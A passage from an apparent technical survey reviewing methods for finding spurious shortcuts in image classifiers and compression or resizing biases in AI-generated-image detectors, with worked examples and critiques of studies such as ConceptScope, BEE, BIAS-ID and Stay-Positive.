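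In a picture of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 when Choi and Lim hid the train and rose to 0.27 when they kept only the train. The train's alignment score for this picture is therefore about 1.17. Hiding the graffiti on the car made almost no difference, and keeping only the graffiti lowered the similarity, so graffiti is a context concept. This fits the earlier finding by Neuhaus and colleagues that graffiti alone can trigger a "freight car" prediction.

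Choi and Lim define a bias as a concept that occurs disproportionately with one class, but the rule for biases is looser. It compares the concept with other concepts in that class, not with its own activation in other classes. If green leaves were prominent in the pictures of every class of small bird, the rule could flag them as a bias for each class, although leaves would not help to tell a hummingbird from a finch.

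Choi and Lim used six datasets with labelled attributes to check that the units respond to what they seem to respond to. They chose the best unit for each attribute using training pictures and tested it on new ones. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 and 0.43 for two captioning models. Backgrounds in Waterbirds scored 0.78, but facial emotions scored only 0.55. Because labels guided the choice of unit, the test shows that a suitable unit exists but doesn't show that someone without labels would find it.

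ConceptScope was also tested on known biases. It was scored by retrieving the ten test pictures in which a flagged concept was most active and counting how many showed the attribute that dominated the corresponding training class. It scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as did two earlier methods. On NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, it scored between 72.9% and 74.0%, depending on the strength of the correlation, while the best earlier method scored between 60.0% and 66.7%.

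On ordinary datasets, ConceptScope flagged an average of 2.45 biases per class, such as necklaces with mannequins in ImageNet and New York City with ice rinks in a collection of scenes. To test whether such concepts affect classifiers, Choi and Lim split ImageNet's test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak. Across 34 networks, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lower when only the target was. This is consistent with the networks using the bias concepts, but pictures with an unusual background may be harder for other reasons, as with the otters on land in *Spuriosity Rankings*.

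CLIP's own associations could also distort the sorting. Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds, and CLIP's similarity to "albatross" was higher for the ocean (0.281) than for the forest (0.252). The ocean's alignment score was still at most 0.88, well below the seabird's 1.05 and 1.15, so the method correctly treated the ocean as context. This suggests the method can tolerate a mild association, but a class such as "puck" would be a harder test. If CLIP associated hockey players closely enough with the word, the players alone would keep the similarity high, and the method could count them as part of what defines a puck.

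### Concepts that resemble a class's weights

A correlation in the data may have no effect on a classifier, as Plumb and colleagues found even for some nearly perfect correlations. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines the weights a classifier learns. The method is called BEE (WASP in an earlier version).

CLIP represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space, so the vector for the words "fire truck" lies near those for photographs of fire trucks. BEE freezes CLIP and trains one layer of class weights on top of it. The weights for class $k$ start as CLIP's vector for the class name, $w^0_k = M(\text{name}_k)$, and training moves them to $w^*_k$. If many pictures of fire trucks also show firemen, the weights for "fire truck" should drift towards the vector for "firemen".

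The candidate concepts come from captions. One model describes the training pictures, a program extracts short phrases, and a filter removes words related to any class. On ImageNet this left 368,170 phrases. BEE scores each phrase $c$ for class $k$ by

$$s_k(c) = w^{*\top}_k M(c) - \min_{k'} w^{*\top}_{k'} M(c),$$

and keeps the highest-scoring phrases, up to the point where the sorted scores level off. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, after which training the layer for a given encoder took about two minutes.

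This score is computed from the final weights, so it doesn't show how much training changed them. Suppose the similarity between the hummingbird weights and "garden" is 0.50 both before and after training, while the similarity to "feeder" rises from 0.20 to 0.45. If the lowest similarity for any other class is 0.10 for both concepts, "garden" scores 0.40 and "feeder" 0.35, so "garden" ranks first even though training did not affect its similarity. The same could be true of firemen, which CLIP may have associated with fire trucks from the start. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate CLIP's contribution from that of the new data.

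To test whether flagged concepts change predictions, a text-to-image model was used to generate 1,000 pictures for each case, which were then checked by hand. The table shows how often the CLIP-based classifier gave the correct label and how often it gave the wrong label that BEE had linked to the added concept.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct, before and after | Linked label, before and after |
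|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% → 5.3% | Fire truck: 0.0% → 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% → 0.9% | Crossword: 0.0% → 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% → 10.6% | American lobster: 0.0% → 37.2% |

The peafowl result is convincing because nearly all the errors went to fire truck, the predicted class, although the pictures contained no fire truck. In the Bernese mountain dog pictures, more than half of the lost accuracy came from predictions of classes other than lobster. Some of those predictions may have been reasonable, since ImageNet has classes for plates and for carbonara. These three cases were selected, so they don't show how often a typical phrase on BEE's lists would change a prediction.

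The size of the effect depends on the pictures. In a smaller test with ChatGPT-4o as the generator, the classifier recognised all 20 peafowl pictured without a firefighter and 10 of the 20 pictured with one. It called the other 10 fire trucks. Păduraru and colleagues report the same rates for photographs from news sites but do not say how many they used.

They also ran the generated peafowl images through networks trained without CLIP, and concluded that the correlation came from ImageNet. All of the networks below recognised the peafowl in every image without firemen.

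| Network | Peafowl recognised among firemen |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 88.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3% |

Training on ImageNet evidently does not always produce this shortcut. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but differ by 50 points, and EfficientNetV2-S was hardly affected. The CLIP-based classifier, at 5.3%, did worse than every network in the table except AlexNet, which suggests that CLIP may have contributed to its error. For the other networks, the study reports only how often they recognised the peafowl, not how often they predicted "fire truck". A control with gardeners in place of the firemen would show how much of the loss comes from adding people of any kind.

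### The claim that no counter-examples are needed

Methods that start from a classifier's errors, such as that of Vitry and colleagues, need images in which the shortcut fails. ImageNet is unlikely to contain peafowl among firemen, so its test set would probably not reveal this error. BEE can still find the association because it examines weights instead of errors.

Păduraru and colleagues tested this by removing every bird on a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training data. They then trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed all classes towards equal similarity to the concepts BEE had flagged. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary training, 46.6% when the penalty used random concepts unrelated to the classes, and 57.9% when it used the flagged concepts, so most of the gain came from the flagged concepts. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 9.6%, 9.4% and 10.4%,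 so the method hardly helped.

The Waterbirds result supports the claim in a limited sense. The training data no longer contained images that separated landbirds from the forests behind them. BEE could still distinguish the two because CLIP had learned about both from other pictures and captions, which in effect supplied the missing counter-examples. Confirming that a particular classifier uses a shortcut still requires new counter-examples, such as the generated peafowl images.

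### Strong connections between concepts that seldom occur together

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the multilayer perceptron block in each layer of the transformer. Only a few of the transcoder's units are active at a time, and people can interpret many of them, as with a sparse autoencoder.

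A unit $s$ in an early layer can affect a unit $t$ in a later one. The transcoder's weights give the strength of this connection:

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W^{s,l}_{\text{dec}},\; W^{t}_{\text{enc}} \Big\rangle.$$

The sum is over what $s$ writes to the layers between the two units, and $W^t_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern that activates $t$. The result doesn't depend on any particular image. But it can be large for two units that are rarely active together, because unrelated concepts share limited space and interfere. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply this result by the share of cases in which both units are active.

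The corrected weights were tested on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the activations of the ten most strongly connected concepts with their averages. This lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. When the ten concepts were chosen by the uncorrected weights, accuracy fell only to 48%.

Chen and colleagues start their search for shortcuts from the unit with the most influence on a class's score. They flag units that connect strongly to it but are seldom active in the same pictures. They measure this on pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other collections, to reduce the effect of any one collection's peculiarities. In an ImageNet-trained transformer, the search flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match shortcuts in Spurious ImageNet, but Chen and colleagues show only these two classes and don't report how many other units the search flagged.

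By their own account, interference can also produce a strong connection between concepts that rarely occur together. Switching off the flagged units and measuring the change in the class score would distinguish a real shortcut from interference, but they do not report that test for either class. It is also unclear whether the search uses the corrected weights. If it does, its two conditions conflict, because a rare pairing lowers the weight.

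The search also defines a shortcut in nearly the opposite way to ConceptScope. ConceptScope flags context that often accompanies the class, whereas Chen and colleagues call a concept causal if it has a strong connection and often occurs with the class. Railway tracks accompany trains in almost any collection of photographs, so the search could label a classifier's reliance on tracks as causal. It could also label part of a bird as spurious if photographs seldom show that part. People still have to interpret each unit and decide whether it belongs to the object.

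Chen and colleagues also removed background concepts from a CLIP-based classifier for Waterbirds, identifying the concepts from separate pictures of land and water backgrounds. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Because the shortcut was known in advance, this experiment doesn't test the search for unknown ones. They do not report results for landbirds on water, which would show whether the classifier had become more likely to predict "waterbird" overall.

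### Attributes taken from captions

Some models, such as vision-language models, have no fixed classes to audit. A model like this can rank pictures by how well they fit any phrase, and its associations then influence which pictures people see. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for such associations without labels or access to the model's weights. They point out that Dammu and Shah's heatmaps do not name the features they highlight, and want results in words instead.

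One model captions every picture, a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering step merges phrases with the same meaning. SPELUNKA then compares how often each attribute $e$ appears in the captions of the top-ranked pictures and in those of the whole collection:

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

It reports an attribute if the difference is statistically reliable and, usually, at least five percentage points. For example, when Parent and colleagues searched a set of faces for "person", the model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling faces by 12.3.

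Captioning models have biases too, but Parent and colleagues argue that these do not change the direction of the result. Suppose the captioner mentions an attribute in a fraction $\alpha$ of the pictures that have it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't. Then, on average,

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

which has the right sign whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. The argument assumes that both fractions are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. That may be false. If 20% of both groups show a feeder, the true difference is zero. But if the captioner mentions 80% of the feeders in the top-ranked pictures, which may be clearer, and 50% of those in the whole collection, the observed rates are 16% and 10%. SPELUNKA could then report an association that does not exist.

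In one test, Parent and colleagues converted half of a set of pictures of televisions to greyscale and searched the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was greyscale, and SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the most biased attribute. After they removed the black-and-white direction from the query vector, greyscale pictures appeared in the results about as often as in the whole set, which supports the claim that the ranking depended on colour.

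Associations found in one collection of faces had the same direction in another for 14 of 15 combinations of model and attribute. Chance is unlikely to explain this agreement, but a captioner that made the same mistakes on both collections could.

A classifier using the 16 attributes with the largest differences predicted which pictures ranked in the top 5%, with an average AUROC of 0.93. The attributes are therefore related to the ranking, but they aren't necessarily spurious. For example, a necklace should help a picture rank highly for "jewelry". Parent and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether an association is relevant or harmful.

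### What the auxiliary models leave out

The table applies each method's rules to four possible shortcuts. Its entries are inferred from those rules, except that Chen and colleagues found the feeder experimentally.

| Possible shortcut | ConceptScope | BEE | Concept circuits | SPELUNKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder in a minority of hummingbird pictures | May rank too low to examine | Possible if captions mention it | Found | Possible if captions mention it |
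| Flowers near hummingbirds | Possible | Filter removes the word | Depends on how often they occur together | Possible if captions mention them |
| Tracks under a train | Possible | Possible if captions mention them | May count as causal | Possible if captions mention them |
| Compression traces | Unlikely | Unlikely | People may not recognise the unit | Unlikely |

ConceptScope may overlook the feeder because it scores only the 20 concepts with the highest mean activation in each class. Singla and Feizi's ranking of neurons had the same weakness. BEE's filter removes flowers because it drops any broader term for a class, and ImageNet has a class for daisies. The filter has to remove such words to avoid reporting parts or kinds of the object itself, but a shortcut can be an object with its own label.

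A vocabulary can also list a concept under the wrong name. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear classifiers trained to detect a concept are often accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it. To show this, the study trained a second detector on pictures that the first had mistaken for the concept, then compared the two. For example, a feeder detector might partly respond to gardens, so an audit using it could attribute an effect of the garden to the feeder. The F1 scores for ConceptScope's units cannot rule this out if the test pictures also show the concept in its usual surroundings.

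The auxiliary model may also differ from the classifier being audited. BEE reads the weights of a layer trained on CLIP, so its lists are only hypotheses about a ResNet-50 or an EfficientNet. The peafowl tests show how much results can vary between networks. ConceptScope's flags are hypotheses about any classifier, because it examines only the data. None of the four studies reports what share of a random sample of its flags would be confirmed by a test that adds or removes the concept and measures the change in a particular classifier's output.

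Xiang and colleagues used a model-generated vocabulary to describe coloured patches beside skin lesions. Such a vocabulary avoids a fixed list but still works only for cues that the model can describe in words. SPELUNKA could report greyscale conversion, even though it affects the whole image, because captions mention black-and-white pictures, but captions rarely mention compression. Păduraru and colleagues also warn that pixel-level cues can be lost from CLIP's vectors, in which case BEE could not detect them even if its list included the right words.

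## Compression, size and other processing differences between real and generated images

Researchers who build a generated-image detector usually collect photographs from the web and make the generated images themselves. A camera or website has already compressed the photographs, and someone may have resized them, while the generated images are often saved straight from the generator. Any trace of these differences predicts the label, so a detector can score almost perfectly without learning anything about generation.

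JPEG compression is the best-known processing difference. It splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The file's header lists the rounding steps in a quantisation table. Larger steps give a smaller file but lose more fine detail. PNG, the format in which researchers often save generated pictures, keeps every pixel exactly.

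A detector normally receives only the decoded pixels, but the rounding leaves faint regularities in them that remain if the picture is saved again as a PNG. The file type is therefore a poor guide to how a picture was processed earlier. For example, Rajan and Lee (2025) point out in *Stay-Positive* that the photographs in LSUN, a collection often used to train detectors, were compressed with WebP, which also discards detail, and then saved as PNG.

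Image size can also reveal the label. Photographs come in many sizes, while a generator typically produces only a few. If a detector needs every input at the same size, the two classes get resized by different amounts, and resizing leaves its own traces.

### Differences in the datasets

GenImage contains over a million photographs and generated images, with the photographs stored as JPEG files and the generated images as PNG files. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of the dataset, showed that detectors trained on it learn from compression and image size. Removing both differences made the detectors more robust to JPEG compression. The paper also reports that this raised the performance of two networks by more than 11 percentage points on generators they had not been trained on, which suggests that the detectors had relied on these differences instead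 of features that transfer better.

Real and generated images can differ in compression even when they share a file format. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces made by StyleGAN, a generator from 2019. All the pictures are JPEG files of the same size. In the 250 pictures they checked from each class, all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another, so a program could label these pictures from the file header alone. The rounding steps in the table add up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces, so the photographs had lost much more detail.

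This does not show that the detectors used the difference. The best one had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces and 0.456 on a set of 80 screenshots, where its confidence interval included 0.5, the result of guessing. The screenshots may have lacked a compression cue that it used on the faces, or it may fail on pictures that are not faces. Re-encoding both classes of faces identically and running the detectors again would help separate these explanations, but Singh and colleagues have not done this. The detectors were trained on other data, so the cue could help them only if they had learned from that data to associate stronger compression with photographs.

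A biased test set can mislead researchers even when the detector was not trained on real and generated pictures. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined a method that uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to reduce a picture to a compact code and rebuild it. Generated pictures should change less than photographs. On 1,500 pictures from GenImage, strong JPEG compression raised the AUROC of one version of this method from 0.740 to 0.762, so compression appeared to make detection easier.

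Zhou and Wang attribute the improvement under compression to the photographs' earlier compression, which meant that a further round initially degraded them less than the PNG pictures. When they first saved every picture as a high-quality JPEG, the improvement halved, from 0.022 to 0.011, so format bias explains part of this anomaly. Almost all of the remaining improvement came from BigGAN, an older generator with low-resolution pictures, for which the AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. Both overall changes are small, and a version with a different distance measure got worse under compression with or without matched formats.

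Image size had a larger effect. With the second distance measure, the AUROC for BigGAN was 0.911 when Zhou and Wang resized the images to 512 pixels and 0.528 when they kept the original resolution. For Midjourney, a commercial generator, it was 0.834 with resizing and 0.989 without. Resizing could thus reverse a ranking of generators by how easy they are to detect.

### BIAS-ID: how far a transformation moves the score

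Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, measure how a detector responds when they compress, resize or otherwise process a picture. Let $C(x)$ be the detector's probability that picture $x$ is generated, and let $T_l(x)$ be the same picture after a transformation $T$ at level $l$, such as JPEG at quality 80. The score shift is

$$\Delta_{T_l}(x) = C(T_l(x)) - C(x).$$

A negative value means the transformation moved the score towards "real", and a positive value means it moved the score towards "generated". The mean score shift $\overline\Delta_{T_l}(X)$ is the average shift over a set of pictures $X$. Both the shift and its mean measure reliance.

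Ricker and colleagues distinguish bias from a lack of robustness. A detector lacks robustness if it performs worse on processed pictures, for instance because compression has erased the traces it relies on. It is biased if processing systematically shifts its outputs towards one class. To tell them apart, they add the mean shifts in the detector's scores for photographs, $X_R$, and generated pictures, $X_F$. If compression only makes the detector less certain, scores for photographs should rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated pictures should fall towards it, so the shifts should cancel.

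The aggregated transformation sensitivity, or ATS, combines the results over a set of levels $L$:

$$\mathrm{ATS}_T(X_R, X_F) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\big|\overline\Delta_{T_l}(X_R) + \overline\Delta_{T_l}(X_F)\big|.$$

The overall ATS runs from 0 to 2. A separate ATS for each class averages that class's mean shifts and keeps the sign. The next table shows the overall ATS for three invented detectors at a single compression level.

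| What the detector uses | Photographs, before and after | Generated pictures, before and after | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of both classes, which compression weakens | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Compression as evidence of a photograph | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Only the generator's traces, which compression weakens | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.6 |

The third row shows a weakness of ATS. This detector has learned nothing about file history, but losing the generator's traces moves its answers in only one direction, so ATS counts the loss as bias. The separate shifts are more informative. In the second row, the scores of photographs also fall, and losing a generator's traces cannot easily explain that because photographs have none.

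### Three detectors trained on different compression

To check the measure on a known shortcut, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching pictures from the generator FLUX. Each detector was a single layer on top of CLIP, whose weights stayed fixed. The photographs came from raw, uncompressed camera files, so the researchers controlled the compression. They held out 200 pictures of each class for testing.

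| Training data | ATS, photographs | ATS, generated | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random JPEG compression in both classes | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only photographs compressed, at quality 80 | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated pictures compressed, at quality 80 | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

Compressing images shifted predictions for both classes towards "real" when only the photographs had been compressed in training, and towards "generated" when only the generated pictures had been, so the direction of the shift showed which class had the compression cue. The first detector's predictions changed much only at the lowest quality, where they shifted in opposite directions for the two classes.

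A standard robustness test would not have distinguished the two biased detectors, because it compresses photographs and generated pictures equally and measures the loss of accuracy, which was very similar for both. The detectors differ when the test pictures have been compressed by different amounts, as pictures on the web have. The second detector tends to classify compressed generated pictures as real, while the third tends to classify compressed photographs as generated.

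The first detector's training data differed from the others' in two ways. It was balanced, and it contained many levels of compression. A detector trained on uncompressed pictures of both classes would show the effect of balance alone.

### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors on 1,000 photographs and matching pictures from eight or more generators. UnivFD, DRCT and RINE use features from CLIP, AIDE combines such features with fine image detail, and SPAI uses the frequencies in a picture. B-Free, from *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024), is trained on data designed to avoid shortcuts. The table shows each detector's sensitivity to JPEG compression, averaged over qualities from 100 down to 10.

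| Detector | Source of training photographs | ATS, photographs | ATS, generated | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | COCO | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | LSUN | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | LSUN | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | COCO | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | LSUN | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | ImageNet | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

The overall ATS can exceed the sum of the two class values because it ignores the sign at each quality level. RINE's class values cancel almost exactly, but its overall ATS is 0.150 because the detector favored one class or the other at individual quality levels.

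AIDE behaves almost exactly like the detector that Ricker and colleagues trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated pictures. AIDE's average score for uncompressed photographs must have been at least 0.547, closer to "generated" than to "real", because the scores dropped by 0.547 on average and cannot fall below zero. Its training data pairs ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion pictures, as GenImage does, so the format difference in GenImage is a likely cause. Ricker and colleagues suggest instead that AIDE depends on high frequencies, which JPEG weakens. Retraining AIDE on pictures with matched compression would test whether the format difference is the cause.

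In this test, compression improved AIDE's accuracy and AUROC, although its answers became more biased. Compression reduced false alarms on photographs faster than it made AIDE miss generated images. Zhou and Wang traced a similar improvement partly to the history of the test images, but here the improvement comes from the detector.

The bias could also have helped some of the detectors that Singh and colleagues tested on faces. The photographs in their set are more strongly compressed than the generated images, and three of the five scores in their system, including the best one, come from versions of AIDE. However, Ricker and colleagues tested only one version of AIDE, and the others may respond differently.

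Rotation changed the scores of all six detectors. Enlarging a picture tended to raise the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI. WebP compression changed the scores of DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG compression did. Converting generated pictures to greyscale lowered SPAI's average score from 0.87 to nearly zero. Ricker and colleagues suggest that SPAI's training photographs included greyscale ones, which would make missing colour a sign of a photograph. Even B-Free became less reliable when they shrank the pictures, and it was more sensitive to JPEG compression on a second pair of datasets.

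BIAS-ID needs neither outlines nor access to the network's weights, and about 500 pictures per generator gave stable results. But it tests only the transformations someone thinks to try, and it does not cover differences in content, such as a training set with many generated portraits and few photographed ones.

### Giving both classes the same history

The simplest remedy is to save all the pictures in the same way, but re-saving only one class can create a new shortcut. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied 169,751 photographs from product reviews, stored as WebP, and 16,776 generated pictures, stored as JPEG. They measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.09 on their test set, because about 9% of the pictures are generated.

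Their strongest detector scored 0.9999, but its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test pictures to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same pictures, so the conversion probably did not destroy the evidence of generation. Those detectors were already weak on this data, however, so they are a limited control.

Kuturin and colleagues then retrained the detector with the generated pictures converted to WebP and the photographs left unchanged. It scored 0.9976 on test pictures prepared in the same way. But it caught only 24.7% of generated pictures in their original format, and the median probability it gave them of being generated was 0.0004. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the WebP conversion, so it tended to classify unconverted pictures as real whether or not they were generated.

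Next, they resized and converted both classes identically. They trained detectors with and without 44 hand-designed measures of fine pixel detail, three times each, and tested them on files in their original formats.

| Detector | Only generated pictures converted | Both classes converted |
|---|---|---|
| With fine-detail measures | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without fine-detail measures | 0.716 | 0.857 |

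Converting both classes raised the PR-AUC by 0.176 on average. The fine-detail measures lowered the PR-AUC while the shortcut was available and raised it afterwards. These measures respond to the traces a generator leaves as well as to compression, so removing them to avoid the shortcut also removes useful evidence.

Giving all the pictures the same final conversion does not remove the traces of earlier processing. When Kuturin and colleagues put test pictures through eight different compression histories, 33.0% crossed the best detector's decision threshold under at least one of them. After conversion, the fine-detail measures alone still separated real from generated pictures with a PR-AUC of 0.7145, compared with 0.254 for guessing. Kuturin and colleagues regard this as leftover information about the files, but part of it could be evidence that the pictures were generated.

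Other studies have controlled the format from the start. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) uses a dataset in which every picture went through the same JPEG procedure with identical quantisation tables. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) retrained its detector on PNG files only, and the detector still performed well on PNG and on two levels of JPEG. This is evidence against a simple JPEG shortcut. But PNG files can contain compressed pictures, as LSUN shows, and a test that treats both classes alike can miss a bias. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, which is another useful check.

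### Matched pairs

Researchers can also make each generated image from a particular photograph, so that the two share as much as possible apart from the generator's traces. Some have a model describe the photograph and use the description as a prompt, but this matches the subject only roughly. The match is closer if a diffusion model or its autoencoder reconstructs the photograph. If the photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder, so does the reconstruction, and neither the bird nor the feeder helps to predict whether an image is real or generated.

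In B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues take this approach by conditioning Stable Diffusion on real photographs and adding further variations in content. They report better and more robust detection across 27 generators. Ricker and colleagues found that B-Free has low sensitivity to JPEG compression, which is independent support. However, B-Free differs from the other detectors in more than its pairs of real and generated images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pairs.

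A reconstruction may still differ from its photograph in fine detail. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) therefore introduces DDA, which first aligns the frequencies of the two pictures and then mixes their pixels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = r\,x_{\text{real}} + (1-r)\,x_{\text{syn}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{syn}}$ is the reconstruction after the frequency step, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 110 in the reconstruction, then $r = 0.3$ gives 107. The mixed picture keeps 70% of the difference and still counts as generated, so the detector has to learn from a weaker signal. But mixing shrinks the generator's traces and any leftover processing difference by the same factor, so the frequency step has to remove differences such as those from compression.

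### Ignoring evidence for the real class

Stay-Positive can be used without identifying which processing difference is causing the problem. Rajan and Lee argue that a picture should count as generated if it contains a generator's traces and as real otherwise, so nothing in the picture should count as evidence that it is real.

They start from a detector whose features $h_i$ are never negative and whose output is

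$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i h_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i h_i + b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability of "generated". Features with positive weights make a picture look generated, and features with negative weights make it look real. After training the detector normally, they keep its features and retrain only the last layer, replacing any negative weight with zero after each step.

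Suppose a WebP-compressed generated picture activates a feature for the generator's traces and a feature for compression, both at 2.0. Their weights are 1.0 and −1.5, respectively. If the constant $b$ is −1, the total is $2 - 3 - 1 = -2$, and the detector classifies the picture as real. If the compression weight were 0, the total would be 1, and the detector would classify the picture as generated. In practice, retraining would also change the other weights and $b$.

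Rajan and Lee first confirmed the shortcut by training one detector with the WebP-compressed LSUN photographs and another without them. Compressing generated images with WebP lowered the first detector's performance and affected the second less. They then applied Stay-Positive to two earlier detectors, Corvi and Rajan, both trained on data that included LSUN. Both became much more robust to WebP compression, and Corvi also became more robust to image shrinking, which its training had linked with photographs.

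The table gives average precision in per cent for other tests. Guessing would score about 33% on the unprocessed pictures from FLUX and aMUSEd, two newer generators, and about 5% on photographs in which a generator redrew part of the scene.

| Test pictures | Corvi, before and after | Rajan, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 57.25 → 99.33 | 80.64 → 90.50 |
| FLUX, compressed or otherwise processed | 74.57 → 94.23 | 87.80 → 91.85 |
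| aMUSEd | 89.18 → 99.80 | 87.20 → 98.11 |
| Photographs with about half the pixels redrawn | 6.13 → 97.48 | 49.69 → 99.66 |

Compression differences cannot explain the gain on the unprocessed FLUX pictures, because there are none. Corvi was trained on images from an older generator that could not reproduce fine details such as text, and it may have used such details as evidence of a photograph, but FLUX can reproduce them. In the redrawn photographs, the evidence for "real" from the untouched half presumably outweighed the evidence from the rest.

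Stay-Positive does not remove shortcuts that count towards "generated". When Rajan and Lee enlarged photographs, the retrained Corvi became more likely to classify them as generated, just as the original had. A feature that is active only when compression traces are missing can also bring the shortcut back, because its weight is positive. Rajan and Lee suspect that this happened when they applied the rule to the whole network from the start, because accuracy on photographs fell. The rule also requires a known family of generators, because a picture from a generator with different traces would count as real.

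### Traces of cameras and processing in general vision encoders

Many detectors are built on networks such as CLIP that were trained for other purposes. These networks have their own processing shortcuts, which *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces to associations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those of plots of land, and exposure times differ between photographs of birds and kitchens. JPEG settings also vary slightly between ImageNet's categories.

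To test whether such associations cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet category and varied how consistently its training pictures used that setting. As the association grew stronger, the networks encoded JPEG settings more clearly. They also relied more on these settings, as pictures with the same setting as the test picture increasingly interfered with recognising its subject. The networks also encoded resizing and camera make more clearly, although the researchers had not linked these to the categories.

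This sensitivity can help to detect generated images. Stojnić and colleagues classified pictures as real or generated by finding the most similar labelled example in a network's features. This was right 57.3% of the time on average with a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, and they report noticeably better results with networks trained with strong JPEG associations. An encoder that preserves faint pixel patterns lets a detector use both the generator's traces and compression traces. Training with blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion reduced the sensitivity, as did an extra layer trained to hide JPEG settings. Either method could discard evidence that a detector needs.

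Generators may also copy these traces from their training photographs. Networks trained on Stable Diffusion images that had all been compressed at the same high quality were about as sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing as networks trained on photographs. If generators do copy the traces, processing every file the same way does not guarantee that the images are free of them.

### Why heatmaps are a poor fit

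A Grad-CAM heatmap can show that a classifier relies on a feeder because the feeder occupies one part of the picture, whereas compression affects the whole picture. If a feature map responds equally to compression traces at every position, the heatmap is uniform. If the traces are slightly stronger in a hummingbird's feathers than in the sky, rescaling the heatmap makes the bird stand out, and a person may conclude that the feathers look artificial. Dammu and Shah's method would flag nothing if both of its heatmaps covered the whole picture.

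Kuturin and colleagues tested 17 kinds of heatmap by deleting the highlighted region and measuring how far the detector's score moved. As a control, they deleted regions chosen without the detector, for example at random. Twelve kinds did better than the control on photographs with a local edit, where some of the evidence should be concentrated, but only eight did on fully generated pictures. No variant of Grad-CAM did better on either. Those heatmaps may still contain information. The results fit the idea that deleting one region has little effect when the rest of the picture carries the same evidence.

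Even an accurate heatmap would not show what the detector had used, as with the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Recompressing the whole image and recording the change in the detector's score directly tests whether the detector relies on compression.

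## Paired edits that show what generated-image detectors respond to

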